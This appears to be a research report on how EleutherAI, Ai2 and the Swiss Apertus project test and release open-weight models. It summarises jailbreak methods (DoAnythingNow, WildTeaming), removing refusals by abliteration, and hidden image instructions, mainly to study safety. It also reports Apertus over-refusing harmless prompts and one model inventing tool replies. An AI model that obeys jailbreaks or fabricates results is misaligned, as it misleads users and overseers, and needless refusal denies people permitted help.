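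Companies have adopted filtering unevenly. OpenAI used it for its gpt-oss open-weight models in August 2025. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the company reported that versions it had trained for misuse did not reach its thresholds for high capability. Moonshot filtered cyberattack material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but O'Brien called the results "pretty weak". A likely reason, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), is that attacking and defending computers draw on much the same knowledge.

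Anthropic published its own encouraging results on filtering in 2025 but later decided against relying on it for chemical and biological weapons. Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards there, said that removing a narrow set of material had little effect, and that removing enough to matter would have made the models much less useful to scientists. Wei gave no figures. Anthropic could also rely on its classifiers, so an imperfect filter helps it less than it helps an open-weight builder.

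EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account of the study, attributes the lack of earlier published work of this kind to two causes. University and nonprofit researchers could seldom afford to train models, and companies that could afford it kept quiet about their data because of competitors and copyright lawsuits. OpenAI, for example, did not say how it had filtered the data for gpt-oss or how much it removed. EleutherAI's publication of a full filtering method, including its failures, is the best evidence so far that a noncommercial builder may do safety work that companies leave undone or unpublished. However, a government institute supplied much of the expertise, and CoreWeave donated chips.

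### What EleutherAI tests and what it has held back

EleutherAI's testing has changed a great deal. The main part of the GPT-NeoX-20B paper reports results on language, mathematics and general knowledge, all measures of capability. Black and colleagues also wanted to test the model's programming, but found the existing tests too difficult and expensive to run. They knew that removing duplicate text makes a model less likely to leak its training data, but they left the duplicates in, partly because they lacked the resources to study the effect at scale. A shortage of money seems to explain both decisions better than indifference does.

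The researchers tested the main Deep Ignorance models for hazardous knowledge in several ways and attacked them repeatedly. Those tests were the purpose of the project, so they don't show that EleutherAI would test a general-purpose model the same way. EleutherAI has not published a frontier safety framework or any other list of test results that would stop a release, though its models are probably too weak to need a full set of weapons tests.

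EleutherAI does not appear to have withheld a finished model because of risk. It delayed the public download of GPT-NeoX-20B by seven days in 2022, but its *Announcing 20B* (2022) describes the delay as a thank-you to the donors of computing power. Leahy has said that the group delayed or suppressed some of its discoveries because they could have sped up dangerous research, but he didn't name them, so outsiders cannot check this.

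The clearest documented case of restraint is a small one. EleutherAI published the Deep Ignorance models, including the unfiltered one, and the filtering code, but O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents that the filter had removed. They described this as an abundance of caution, since the biology in those documents was only a stand-in for dangerous biology.

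## Ai2 and Olmo: full disclosure by a philanthropic institute

Ai2, the institute that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014, publishes nearly everything about its Olmo language models, including their training text, training code and unfavorable test results. This disclosure has helped outsiders find faults in Olmo and trace their causes, but Ai2 has no published rule for when to withhold a model from release.

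### What Ai2 releases and why

Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025 in two sizes, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) calls the published material the "model flow", meaning every stage, dataset and intermediate version of the model. The main training data is nearly 6 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers, code and other text. Ai2 also released the 9-trillion-token pool it drew them from, so outsiders can see what it chose not to use.

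Ai2 also published the post-training data, under the name Dolci. Much of the post-training method came from Tülu 3, an open recipe that Ai2 released in 2024. Post-training had three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In preference training, it is given pairs of answers and learns to favour one of each pair. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers and receives rewards for good ones. Ai2 made two main versions this way. Olmo 3 Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly.

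Ai2's *Open research is the key to unlocking safer AI* (2024) explains why the institute thinks this openness helps make AI safer. A crude safeguard might block any request containing the word "kill", including a question about how to kill the lights. To build a better one, researchers need to know what a model has learned and from which data, which a company's API doesn't show. Ai2 argues that researchers who study closed models can only report individual failures, which the company then patches one at a time without documenting how.

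Like Leahy's case for releasing EleutherAI's models, this supports giving access to researchers better than it supports giving it to everyone.

### From use restrictions to an open licence

Ai2 initially placed restrictions on what it released. In August 2023 it published Dolma, the training data for the first Olmo models, under ImpACT, a licence it had designed itself. The idea came from Alvaro Herrasti, an Ai2 researcher who pitched a "software license for the common good" at an internal event in 2022, according to GeekWire's *Allen Institute for AI takes new approach to managing AI risks*.

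Under this scheme, Ai2 rated each dataset or model as low, medium or high risk, and the rating determined what users could do with it.

| | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use it and build on it internally | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pass on the original | Yes | No | No |
| Pass on something made from it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Obey the list of forbidden uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |

*Dolma* (2023), the data sheet for the first version, describes a collection of 3 trillion tokens rated medium risk. That rating allowed users to release models trained on Dolma but not Dolma itself. Anyone releasing such a model had to bind the next user to the same restrictions and fill in a short public report on the model's purpose. If a user broke the restrictions and did not fix the violation within 30 days, Ai2 could say so on its website. BigScience's licence for BLOOM had similar restrictions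 on use, but no risk ratings and no such penalty.

In April 2024 Ai2 replaced this licence with ODC-BY, a standard open-data licence that asks users only to credit the source. Ai2's *Making a switch* (2024) explains that researchers had used Dolma in ways the institute hadn't expected, such as working out what data closed models might have learned from or training multilingual models. These researchers had told Ai2 that such work needed a more flexible licence. People who had already downloaded Dolma could use it under the new terms.

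Ai2 gave no evidence that the risk had fallen or that the restrictions had failed. It had tried them for eight months, which was probably too short to learn whether they deterred anyone. But the restrictions probably hindered researchers more than they protected the public. Anyone can collect much of Dolma's text from the web, so a spammer had little reason to accept Ai2's terms. Ai2 instead cited precautions it had taken with the data, such as removing some personal information and hateful content. It did not mention dangerous technical knowledge, which EleutherAI later filtered out of its experimental models.

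The ImpACT ratings were the closest Ai2 came to the risk tiers in companies' safety frameworks, but they only set the terms of a release. A high rating would have barred users from redistributing a model but would not have stopped Ai2 from publishing it.

### How Olmo learns to refuse

Ai2 initially gave Olmo no refusal training. An early instruction-following version from 2024 had no safety data because Ai2 intended it for people studying language model safety. Later that year, Ai2 was exploring how to add such data, and it built several tools that it now uses on Olmo.

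One of them, WildTeaming, collects tricks that real users have tried on chatbots and recombines them into new attacks. Ai2 used it to create WildJailbreak, a dataset of 262,000 training examples. Another tool, WildGuard, is a classifier that detects whether a user's request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the model refused. Ai2 trained it on WildGuardMix, a dataset of 92,000 labelled examples covering 13 kinds of risk. A third dataset, CoCoNot, covers requests that a model should decline for other reasons, such as questions it cannot answer.

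All three datasets went into Olmo 3. They supplied about 86,000 of the 2.25 million supervised fine-tuning examples for the larger Think model (just under 4%) and about 6% of the prompts in its preference training. The reinforcement learning data had no safety category. Ettinger and colleagues used DeepSeek R1 to generate answers to the safety prompts for supervised fine-tuning. Olmo 3 Think therefore learned to handle dangerous requests partly by imitating a model from DeepSeek, one of the companies that the Future of Life Institute's experts gave a failing grade on safety.

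### Scores at each stage

Ai2 tested safety after every stage of post-training and published the results. Its safety score is the average of six benchmarks, on a scale where 100 is best. Most of the benchmarks present harmful requests, often disguised by a jailbreak, and measure how often the model refuses or gives a safe answer. One of them, DoAnythingNow, uses 300 prompts based on a well-known trick that tells the model it has no rules. Two of the six also include harmless requests that look harmful, so a model that refused everything would lose points.

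| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | 64.8 | 65.3 | 83.6 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

Ai2 also published some poor results that are not apparent from the averages. It released the larger Think model, its flagship in November 2025, even though the model refused only 20% of the DoAnythingNow prompts and 26% of the harmful requests in WildJailbreak's test set.

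Three weeks later Ai2 released Olmo 3.1 Think, which had spent another 21 days in reinforcement learning on 224 chips. The new version refused 55% of the DoAnythingNow prompts and 72% of WildJailbreak's harmful requests, but it also answered only 92% of the harmless ones, down from nearly 100%. This was the largest safety gain in the project, and it came from repeating training data that had no safety category. Ettinger and colleagues focus on mathematics, reasoning and following instructions when they discuss the extra training, and describe most other scores as largely unchanged. The safety gain looks accidental, and the next run could just as easily lower the score.

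These numbers also depend heavily on WildGuard, Ai2's own classifier, which judged the answers in all six benchmarks. Olmo trained on prompts from the same collection as WildGuard. If WildGuard consistently misses some kind of harmful answer, Olmo could give such answers without losing points. Two of the six test sets also come from the same projects as the training data, although Ai2 removed training examples that closely matched test questions. Ai2 removed the Think models' written reasoning before scoring, so dangerous details that appeared only there would not have counted.

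Ai2 partly dealt with this by adding four benchmarks it had not used during development. On StrongReject, a jailbreak benchmark with a different classifier, the larger Think model scored 80.8 in November and 90.5 after the extra training, so the improvement was probably real. But Olmo 3.1 Think did worse on a bias test, giving more stereotyped answers to ambiguous questions than the November version.

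A company could run all these tests cheaply, and many do. Ai2 is unusual in having published the score for every benchmark at every stage, so a reader can see which stage made the model better or worse.

### Hazard tests and the power to stop a release

One of the four added benchmarks was WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge that EleutherAI used in its filtering study. Ai2 asked 734 of its questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The model's score rose as it became more capable, from 60% after supervised fine-tuning to about 67% for Olmo 3.1 Think.

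A high WMDP score does not show that a model could help someone make a weapon, and Ai2's published safety tests include nothing like the more direct tests that Anthropic and OpenAI run. Ai2 treats the WMDP result as one score among many and leaves it out of the safety average.

Ai2's *Research principles* call safety work "never done" but set no danger thresholds or conditions for release. In 2024 the institute said it had set up a Safety Committee and a Safety Review Board to review its research and uphold ethical standards, but it did not say whether either could block a model. It also announced a partnership with an outside institute for red-teaming. Ai2 may have an internal review that could stop a release, but it has published no framework committing it to do so.

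Its other safeguards apply to users and are weak. Ai2's card for the larger Think model says the model is for research and education, in line with the institute's Responsible Use Guidelines. But Ai2 released it under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that allows any use, so this statement is closer to a request than a rule. Ai2 also warns that users can "easily" prompt a related group of Olmo 3 models to produce harmful content.

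The safety tool WildGuard had stricter terms than Olmo, since users had to agree to the guidelines before downloading it. In June 2024 the user Mihaiii reported in *The link to the AI2 responsible user guidelines is broken* that the link to those guidelines didn't work, and it was then corrected.

Ai2 has more control over the chatbots and other services it hosts. Its *Terms and Conditions of Use* (2024) require users to follow the guidelines and allow Ai2 to suspend those who don't, but they also say that Ai2 "assumes no responsibility for monitoring" what users do. Lawyers often write such clauses to limit liability, so Ai2 may still monitor them.

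The lack of a framework has probably done little harm so far. Olmo 3 was no more capable than the best open-weight models of its size that companies had already published, so withholding it would have done little to hinder attackers. The lack of a framework would matter if Ai2 built a much stronger model, because Ai2 would then have to decide what counts as too dangerous when the model was already finished and awaiting release.

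### Goodfire traces a fault to its training examples

Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, provided the best example of what Ai2's disclosure makes possible. In September 2026, Ai2 described how Goodfire had used the Dolci data to investigate a fault in Olmo.

Preference training had made Olmo better in general but also more willing to comply with harmful requests, such as those for dangerous instructions presented as part of a story. Goodfire traced part of the change to particular pairs of answers in Dolci in which the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected answer refused.

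The way Ai2 built many of these pairs suggests how this happened. It took the preferred answer from Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and the rejected answer from a version about one fiftieth of the size. The larger model usually gives the better answer to a mathematics problem, but it may also give a competent and dangerous reply to a harmful request that the smaller one declines. In Ai2's tests, Qwen 3 32B without written reasoning refused only 26% of WildJailbreak's harmful requests. If nobody checks the pairs for safety, some of them will teach the model to comply with harmful requests that the safety data is meant to teach it to refuse.

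Ai2's report shows the effect. During preference training, the larger Instruct model's refusal rate on WildJailbreak's harmful requests fell from 84% to 52%. Its rate of answering the harmless requests rose from 87% to nearly 100%, so the same stage also removed most of its over-refusal. The overall safety score fell by only about three points, so a reader who looked at that score alone would have missed the change.

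Goodfire then tested targeted changes meant to reduce the harmful compliance. It compared the results with Ai2's official versions of the model from before and after each stage to see whether compliance fell and whether Olmo kept its other improvements. Leon Bergen, one of the researchers, said they "didn't have to guess" which part of the process had caused an effect, because they could change one part and measure the result.

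They also developed a way to predict, before a full training run, which behaviours a set of preference pairs would strengthen. The method revealed that preference training had made Olmo more likely to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish. Nobody would have thought to test for this change. The same method could also find dangerous behaviour that no benchmark covers.

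A company could study its own data in the same way and fix a fault before release. Outsiders could find the cause of the fault in Olmo only because Ai2 had published the pairs. But Goodfire's study appeared ten months after Olmo 3 came out, when Ai2 could no longer change the copies people had downloaded, so publishing the pairs could not replace checking them before training.

### Who pays for Olmo

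Ai2 estimates that the 56 days of computing for the larger Think model would have cost about $2.75 million at market rates. That is cheap for a language model, but the estimate leaves out salaries and most of the earlier experiments. Money also limited the work in small ways. Testing took 10–20% of the computing budget while Ai2 was developing the recipe for its smaller model. Ai2 ended the extra training that raised Olmo's safety score because it ran short of computing, although the model was still improving.

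In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia awarded Ai2 $152 million, about half from each, to build open models for scientific research. Nvidia sells chips used to train models, so it gains when more people build models, as do several of EleutherAI's backers. The award can cover safety tests, but they are not its purpose.

Ai2's main funder moved to grants based on specific proposals. An institute with a general grant can choose to spend a month on adversarial tests of its own model, but under proposal-based funding it must first persuade the funder, which is hard when the tests may find nothing. The change does not rule out safety work, and a funder that cared about safety could require it in proposals.

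Ali Farhadi, Ai2's chief executive and one of the Olmo 3 researchers, left in March 2026, and at least ten staff members moved to Microsoft. The chair of Ai2's board spoke publicly about how expensive large models had become. Ai2 has no shares to sell, so it must raise that money through gifts and grants.

Researchers had always moved in both directions between industry and nonprofits. Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* describes wanting a well-paid industry job with intellectual freedom, joining Hugging Face in 2022, and moving to Ai2 after meeting one of its researchers at a conference the next year. When Ai2 introduced its first licences, it complained to GeekWire that academic research benefits companies "but not the other way around". The departures to Microsoft also benefited a company, which gained people who had learned to build models at a nonprofit.

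Ai2 kept building models after the departures. On 30 November 2026 it released Olmicro, a set of five small models with their training code, logs and intermediate versions, as the first of four releases planned for that week. The largest has 2.7 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many as the larger Olmo 3 models. Ai2 made them small so that researchers could compare models of different sizes, much as they do with EleutherAI's Pythia. Their size therefore does not prove that the institute has given up on larger models, though an institute that cannot compete on scale can still do this kind of work.

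Ai2 has also continued its safety research with *FairStress*, an October 2026 benchmark that asks a model to choose between two people, such as job applicants, and then presses it to change its answer. A model may pick the stronger candidate regardless of race, yet give way more easily when the pressure favours one group. Ai2 found such differences in Olmo and in models from large companies, and it is adding the benchmark to its software for testing Olmo. This is careful work on a harm that Ai2 has long studied, but it does not fill the gap in tests for weapons or cyberattacks.

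The departures could have hurt safety research on Olmo much more if Ai2 had been secretive. Goodfire published its study six months after Farhadi left, using data and intermediate models that Ai2 had already made public.

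## Apertus: a Swiss public model with a formal release review

Apertus is a family of language models that two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre build with public money. Like Ai2, the builders publish the weights, training data and code. They also review each model for dangers before releasing it, and a serious finding can stop the release. BigScience, EleutherAI and Ai2 have published nothing comparable.

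### The builders and their two versions

ETH Zurich and EPFL, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, lead Apertus with CSCS, the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. They train the models on Alps, a CSCS supercomputer in Lugano. When CSCS (2026) announced the latest version, it described the long-term goal as a sovereign AI infrastructure that gives people an open alternative to commercial models. Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich, one of the project's three leaders, said Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

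The builders released version 1.0 in September 2025 in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,800 languages, with about 40% of the text not in English. For version 1.5, released on 24 July 2026, they trained the same two models further to understand images and audio and to handle documents four times as long. They gave the larger model only half the planned additional training, to free computing power for the next Apertus project.

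### What the builders keep out of the training data

*Apertus v1 Technical Report* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) sets out data rules that the builders kept for version 1.5. The most unusual rule concerns websites that object to AI training. Many sites use a file called robots.txt to list pages that automated crawlers should not visit. Dataset makers who check this file usually do so only when they copy a page, so a site that objects later remains in the older copies.

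The Apertus team applied websites' AI crawler opt-outs retroactively. It ranked websites by how much text they contributed, then downloaded the January 2025 robots.txt files for the top million English sites and the top million non-English sites. If a site's file blocked AI crawlers, the team deleted that site's pages from every web crawl it used, going back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the rest.

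Under the rule, owners can refuse, but the team doesn't ask for their consent. If a site has no robots.txt file, the team treats its text as usable. For version 1.5, the team used MINT-1T, a collection of web pages with images, and removed the sites known to object, which discarded about 2% of the collection. Keeping only pages from sites whose robots.txt files it had on record would have discarded about 96%. Some image collections don't record which page a picture came from, so the team could not check them for objections.

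The team also uses no paywalled material and takes code only under permissive licences. For version 1.5, it checked mixed collections of images and audio part by part and excluded any part whose licence allowed only noncommercial or research use, or required people to share their own work on the same terms.

To protect privacy, the team replaced email addresses, internet addresses and bank account numbers in the text with markers. Like BigScience's redaction, this method misses names. The team did not apply it to mathematics or code, where it too often mistook harmless strings for personal data. The team also trained classifiers to recognise toxic text in nine languages and removed the 5% of documents in each language that scored as most toxic.

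The last measure, a method called Goldfish loss, works during training. A language model normally learns to predict every token of a text, and it can recite a passage that appears often enough in its training data. Goldfish loss skips a random selection of tokens, about 2% in version 1.0, so the model tends to make mistakes when reproducing a long passage. To test this, the builders planted extracts from old Project Gutenberg books in the training data and repeated them up to 128 times. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that the method suppressed word-for-word recall even at 128 repetitions, with no loss of general performance.

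Like BigScience's rules, these protect writers, website owners and people whose details appear online. They do little to limit what a malicious user could learn from the model, because none of them removes hazardous technical knowledge the way EleutherAI's biology filter did. The builders also relied on the original publishers to filter images and audio, and did not scan the images comprehensively for sexual or violent content.

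### A charter with eleven articles

The builders released version 1.0 with the Swiss AI Charter, a statement of how the model should behave. The charter draws on Swiss constitutional traditions such as neutrality, consensus-building and respect for several languages and cultures. Its eleven articles each cover one principle. Under Article 4, the model should protect safety and refuse harmful requests. Article 10 requires that humans keep ultimate control and rules out "any form of self-preservation or power-seeking".

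The builders surveyed 163 Swiss residents about whether they agreed with the charter. On average, 97% of those who took a side said a chatbot should usually or always follow a given article, and 91% of all respondents said it should always follow the article on preventing harm. This is weak evidence that the charter captures distinctively Swiss values, since few people anywhere would object to accurate answers or polite language. The difficult cases arise when principles conflict, and respondents ranked the article on resolving such conflicts among the less important.

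Version 1.0 used the charter only for controversial subjects. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B first sorted training prompts into factual ones and controversial ones, where the answer depends on a person's values. Its labels matched those of human volunteers 73% of the time, though the volunteers often disagreed among themselves. Several models then wrote answers to the roughly 73,000 controversial prompts. Qwen was given the whole charter and scored each answer from 1 to 9, and the builders trained Apertus to favour high-scoring answers.

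For version 1.5 they replaced the scores with written criticism, as Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) explain in *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report*. The new stage came at the end of post-training and used 8,354 prompts about safety and values. For each prompt it worked as follows:

1. Apertus writes an answer.
2. A judge model, a newer Qwen, reads the answer and the charter and writes feedback on how the answer could follow the charter more closely.
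3. The builders add this feedback to the prompt and record how it changes the probability that Apertus gives to each token of its answer.
4. They train Apertus to produce those changed probabilities when it sees the prompt without the feedback.

The whole stage took two hours. The builders also tried letting Apertus criticise its own answers, which made it follow the charter better but lowered its mathematics scores by about 3%. They therefore kept Qwen as the judge, a trade-off a company might also make.

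Only the 8B model went through this stage before release. The builders skipped it for the 70B model because it seemed to damage that model's mathematics in early trials. After the release, they traced the damage to mismatched settings in the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. With the settings corrected, the stage improved the 70B model's charter score by only 2.4%, so skipping it probably made little difference.

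### Charter scores and over-refusal

Xu and colleagues tracked both models through post-training. The charter score is a win rate adjusted for answer length, and a higher score means closer adherence to the charter. The over-refusal rate is the share of prompts the model declined in the hard part of OR-Bench, a set of requests that look harmful but are mostly harmless.

| After this stage | 8B charter score | 8B over-refusal | 70B charter score | 70B over-refusal |
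|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 33.4% | 3.6% | 41.7% | 2.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 34.3% | 7.6% | 50.9% | 24.7% |
| Preference training | 56.8% | 79.0% | 72.2% | 67.6% |
| Charter stage | 66.7% | 81.5% | Not used | Not used |

Xu and colleagues warn that a model should refuse some of these prompts, so the figures show a trend rather than the true rate of over-refusal. The trend is still steep, and the builders also found when testing the models by hand that Apertus often declined prompts that merely resembled harmful ones. They say that reducing this caution without weakening safety is an open problem.

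Most of the increase came from preference training, which also produced the largest gains in charter score, and little came from the charter stage. About a third of the 70B model's increase came earlier, during reinforcement learning. Apertus's preference training used prompts from Dolci, the data Ai2 had assembled to train its own Olmo models. Ai2's preference training made its larger Instruct model answer more requests, both harmless and harmful. The Apertus team kept the prompts but replaced Ai2's answers with new ones judged by Qwen models, and its models became far more reluctant to answer. The judges scored qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, but not harmlessness. However, about 11% of the prompts came from safety datasets, and the judges may have rated refusals to those prompts highly, which could have taught Apertus to refuse similar requests.

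These precautions give only partial protection. The 8B model complied with 1.3% of direct harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard safety test, but with 31.5% when testers used human-written jailbreaks. Averaged over both kinds of request, the attack success rate was 26.5% for the 8B model and 29.1% for the 70B model. Both rates are lower than version 1.0's and the 39.2% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, but far higher than the 1.6% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B. The models' tendency to continue toxic text in several languages rose slightly from version 1.0 but stayed low.

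The builders used only three of their safety benchmarks to guide this training and held out the rest as a check. This makes the scores more trustworthy than Olmo's, because Ai2 trained and tested its model partly on data from the same projects.

Apertus also falls short of Article 11 of its charter, which requires the model to be clear about what it is. Version 1.5's responses sometimes name another company as its maker, especially in less common languages. Version 1.0 did not have this problem. Xu and colleagues suspect that it comes from training on text written by other models.

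### The review before release

Anyone who downloads Apertus can remove its refusals, so the builders do not rely on refusals when they decide whether a model is safe to publish. To test whether a model would be useful to a malicious person, they examine both the normal version and a copy with its refusals removed. They make the copy through abliteration, which finds the pattern in the model's internal activity that goes with refusing and removes it from the weights.

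With the normal models, the testers play a malicious user who pretends to have innocent reasons and spreads the questions over several conversations. They run each test in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. They chose Serbian, written in Cyrillic script, because there is less training data in it and many people in Switzerland speak it.

The project's safety and security lead then recommends whether to release the model. This recommendation and the full test report inform the decision. According to Xu and colleagues, a single risk can block the release if it is likely and severe. The builders keep the detailed test criteria private because the criteria could help an attacker, but outsiders can ask for the report.

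| Risk | What the testers tried | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, explosive and other indiscriminate weapons | Asking how to make one at home | Stripped copies gave realistic-looking recipes, but none was sufficient by itself or went beyond what is on the web |
| Military and insurgent knowledge | Asking for information useful in an attack | Nothing useful, even from stripped copies |
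| Propaganda | Generating fake profiles, posts and short articles in less common languages | Free online detectors could still recognise the text |
| Sexual abuse, especially of children | Requests based on Swiss Supreme Court cases | More refusals than version 1.0, and about as many as similar open-weight models |
| Cyberattacks | Planning, supporting and hiding an attack | Limited usefulness, well below other common open-weight models |
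| Instructions hidden in images | White text on a white background, for example | The models did not follow them |
| Disinformation | Known false stories and questions about disputed territories | Little repetition of the stories and little bias |
| Harmful health advice | Questions that assume a dangerous claim is true | The models warned the user, except in Serbian |
| Defamation | Asking about private people and an invented lawsuit | The models nearly always rejected the lawsuit, except in Serbian |

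The testers found no reason to block version 1.5, so the review has not yet shown whether the builders would hold back a finished model.

The review's most valuable feature is that it tested copies of the model with refusals removed. A test of the normal model would mostly have measured refusals, which an attacker can remove. But removing refusals adds no knowledge, and a determined attacker could also train the model on dangerous material, as O'Brien and colleagues did with EleutherAI's filtered models. OpenAI ran a more demanding check on its gpt-oss models by testing versions it had trained for misuse.

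The propaganda test was less convincing because few people run a social media post through a detector before believing it. In 2019, Cornell researchers studying GPT-2 asked whether readers found its articles credible, which is a closer measure of the actual harm.

The results in Serbian are the most worrying part of the review. The models warned less reliably about bad health advice, more readily accepted the invented lawsuit and refused fewer questions about weapons. Serbian was the only less common language the testers used throughout. The builders trained Apertus on more than 1,800 languages and present this breadth as one of its main purposes, so the same weaknesses probably exist in many languages nobody checked.

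Several of the verdicts also depend on comparing Apertus with the web or with other open-weight models. As with Olmo, this makes sense while stronger models are already free to download. But the comparison becomes easier to pass whenever a company publishes a more capable model, so a future Apertus could be much more dangerous than this one and still pass.

### The outside testers

The builders gave three outside organisations early access to the models, including the stripped copies. Spiez Laboratory, part of the Federal Office for Civil Protection, received them to test whether they could help with weapons. The Cyber-Defence Campus, part of the defence department's procurement and technology agency, looked at the overall risk. The security company Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland tested whether the models could help with cyberattacks, and found that Apertus could not produce structured output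 reliably enough to automate the attacks.

These organisations have expertise that a university team lacks, and a project with federal backing may find it easier to get their help. Two of the three belong to the same federal government that funds the universities. They are independent of the people who built the model, but not of the state that wants a sovereign one. Xu and colleagues summarise Orange's results but give no separate findings from Spiez, so readers cannot tell how far the laboratory agreed with the internal verdict on weapons. (Idiap, a Swiss research institute, has also red-teamed Apertus independently.)

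Another 15 organisations tried the models a month before release to see whether they worked in practice. One of them, OnPrem.ai, found that the 70B model sometimes called an outside program for information and then made up the reply instead of waiting for it. OnPrem.ai traced this to a faulty setting and confirmed before the release that the corrected setting worked. The builders' own tests had missed the problem, which suggests that early outside access is useful even when testers aren't checking whether a model could help someone build weapons.

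### What the review left out

The weapons test assumed a moderately skilled attacker working at home. The builders excluded biological weapons because making them takes specialised equipment, and nuclear weapons because the parts are hard to obtain and assemble. They consider such tests important for frontier models but not a main concern for a medium-sized one.

This is reasonable for nuclear weapons but harder to accept for biology, since the attacker who most worries biosecurity specialists may be someone with access to a laboratory. The builders did run the WMDP test of hazardous knowledge, and the 70B model answered 56.7% of the questions correctly, almost the same as Llama 3.3 70B. As with Olmo, such a score is weak evidence of how much the model would help an attacker in practice. Spiez may have examined biology too, since the builders asked it to cover the whole range of weapons.

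Xu and colleagues also compared their tests with two standard lists of AI risks, one from the US standards agency NIST and one from the industry group MLCommons, and marked the gaps:

- **Emotional reliance on the model:** the builders planned to use a benchmark called INTIMA but did not get it working in time.
- **Suicide and self-harm:** HarmBench covers this only in part. The builders also tested it by hand, but did not report the results because they could not be sure the tests measured the right thing.
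- **Professional advice:** they tested health advice but not financial, legal or electoral advice.
- **Nonviolent crime:** they tested very little, because the law differs so much between countries.
- **Sexual crimes against adults:** they had fewer test cases than for crimes against children.

Few builders publish a list of the tests they did not finish, and the Apertus list is good evidence of honest disclosure. It also shows that an incomplete test did not delay the release. Emotional reliance and self-harm are among the likelier dangers for ordinary chatbot users, and they can arise without an attacker. BigScience also ran out of time for some of its privacy work.

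The builders evaluated Apertus's tool use only in single steps, and they say that version 1.5 is not designed to work as an agent. They did not test whether Apertus could carry out long tasks by itself, an ability that commercial labs examine because of fears about automated AI research.

### The gated download and the EU documents

Users can get version 1.5 from Hugging Face only after agreeing to an acceptable-use policy. The site records who has agreed, and the builders can use these records to send updates. This is a much weaker gate than Meta's for OPT-175B, because nobody judges applicants' reasons for wanting the model. The Apache 2.0 licence, which Olmo also uses, lets anyone pass the weights on. The gate's main benefit is probably that the builders can warn users about faults found later, which neither BigScience nor EleutherAI could easily do.

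Whoever runs the model is then responsible for everyday safety. Hernández-Cano and colleagues advised people to deploy version 1.0 only after extensive adjustment and further testing for their purpose. When Current AI, an international partnership for public AI, launched a chatbot built on Apertus, EPFL stressed in *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot* that it neither operates the chatbot nor manages its deployment or user data. CSCS does host version 1.5 for its own academic users, and could in principle block a user or withdraw the model there.

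The builders also published two documents that follow the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models. One summarizes the training data using the European Commission's template. The other, which they published voluntarily, covers transparency and copyright under the EU's code of practice. They do not claim that either document satisfies a legal duty. Both deal with data and openness rather than dangerous capabilities, because the EU's AI Act reserves its main safety-testing duties for models above a threshold that depends largely on training compute.

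### Criticism from users

Version 1.0 disappointed many people who tried it. Within weeks some were calling it "unusable" and complaining that it could not answer basic questions, as Ibrahim (2026) recounts in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, an article for the public broadcaster's site Swissinfo. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, estimated that version 1.0 was about two years behind the best American models at release. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the project's community work, replied that Apertus was never meant to rival ChatGPT and is a foundation for others to adapt.

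By September 2026 people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times, and Lavrovsky knew of at least 70 organisations or projects using it. The canton of Ticino is moving its translation of official documents to Apertus, partly to avoid sending sensitive files to a commercial provider. The Zurich agency Liip, which has not yet used Apertus for clients, found that version 1.5 gives more useful answers and more readily declines when it lacks information. In the builders' own tests, the 8B model also declined more often, refusing to answer 87% of questions about things that do not exist, up from 27% for version 1.0. But it still gave false answers to about 70% of short factual questions about real things.

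The data rules explain some of the weakness. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages, told Ibrahim that a truly open model has to do without some data, so it performs less well. Companies can use licensed or undisclosed material that the Swiss team excludes.

This weakness also keeps Apertus fairly safe. Xu and colleagues write that the main defence against malicious use is "capability limitations, rather than alignment". In the project's roadmap, the builders plan to release version 2.0 in 2027, and they want it to be more capable. If they succeed, they will lose some of that defence, and the reviewers may have to decide a much less clear case than version 1.5.

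## State-backed models in the UAE, South Korea and Singapore

A government that wants a sovereign model can have a public institute build it, pay companies to build it, or adapt a model that someone else has trained. The United Arab Emirates, South Korea and Singapore have each tried a different option.

| | UAE | South Korea | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Falcon | Entries in a national competition | SEA-LION |
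| Sponsor | Government of Abu Dhabi | Ministry of Science and ICT | Government of Singapore |
| Builder | Technology Innovation Institute, a state research centre | Companies leading consortia | AI Singapore, a national research programme |
| Main aim | Advanced open models made in the UAE | Domestic models close to the world's best | Models that handle Southeast Asian languages |
| Starting point | Training from scratch | Training from scratch | Mostly other developers' open models |

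### Falcon and its changing licences

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) released Falcon-40B, with 40 billion parameters, in May 2023. Its first licence required businesses to pay TII 10% of anything they earned from the model above $1 million a year. Within days TII dropped the royalty and switched to Apache 2.0, the permissive licence that Ai2 and the Swiss universities also use.

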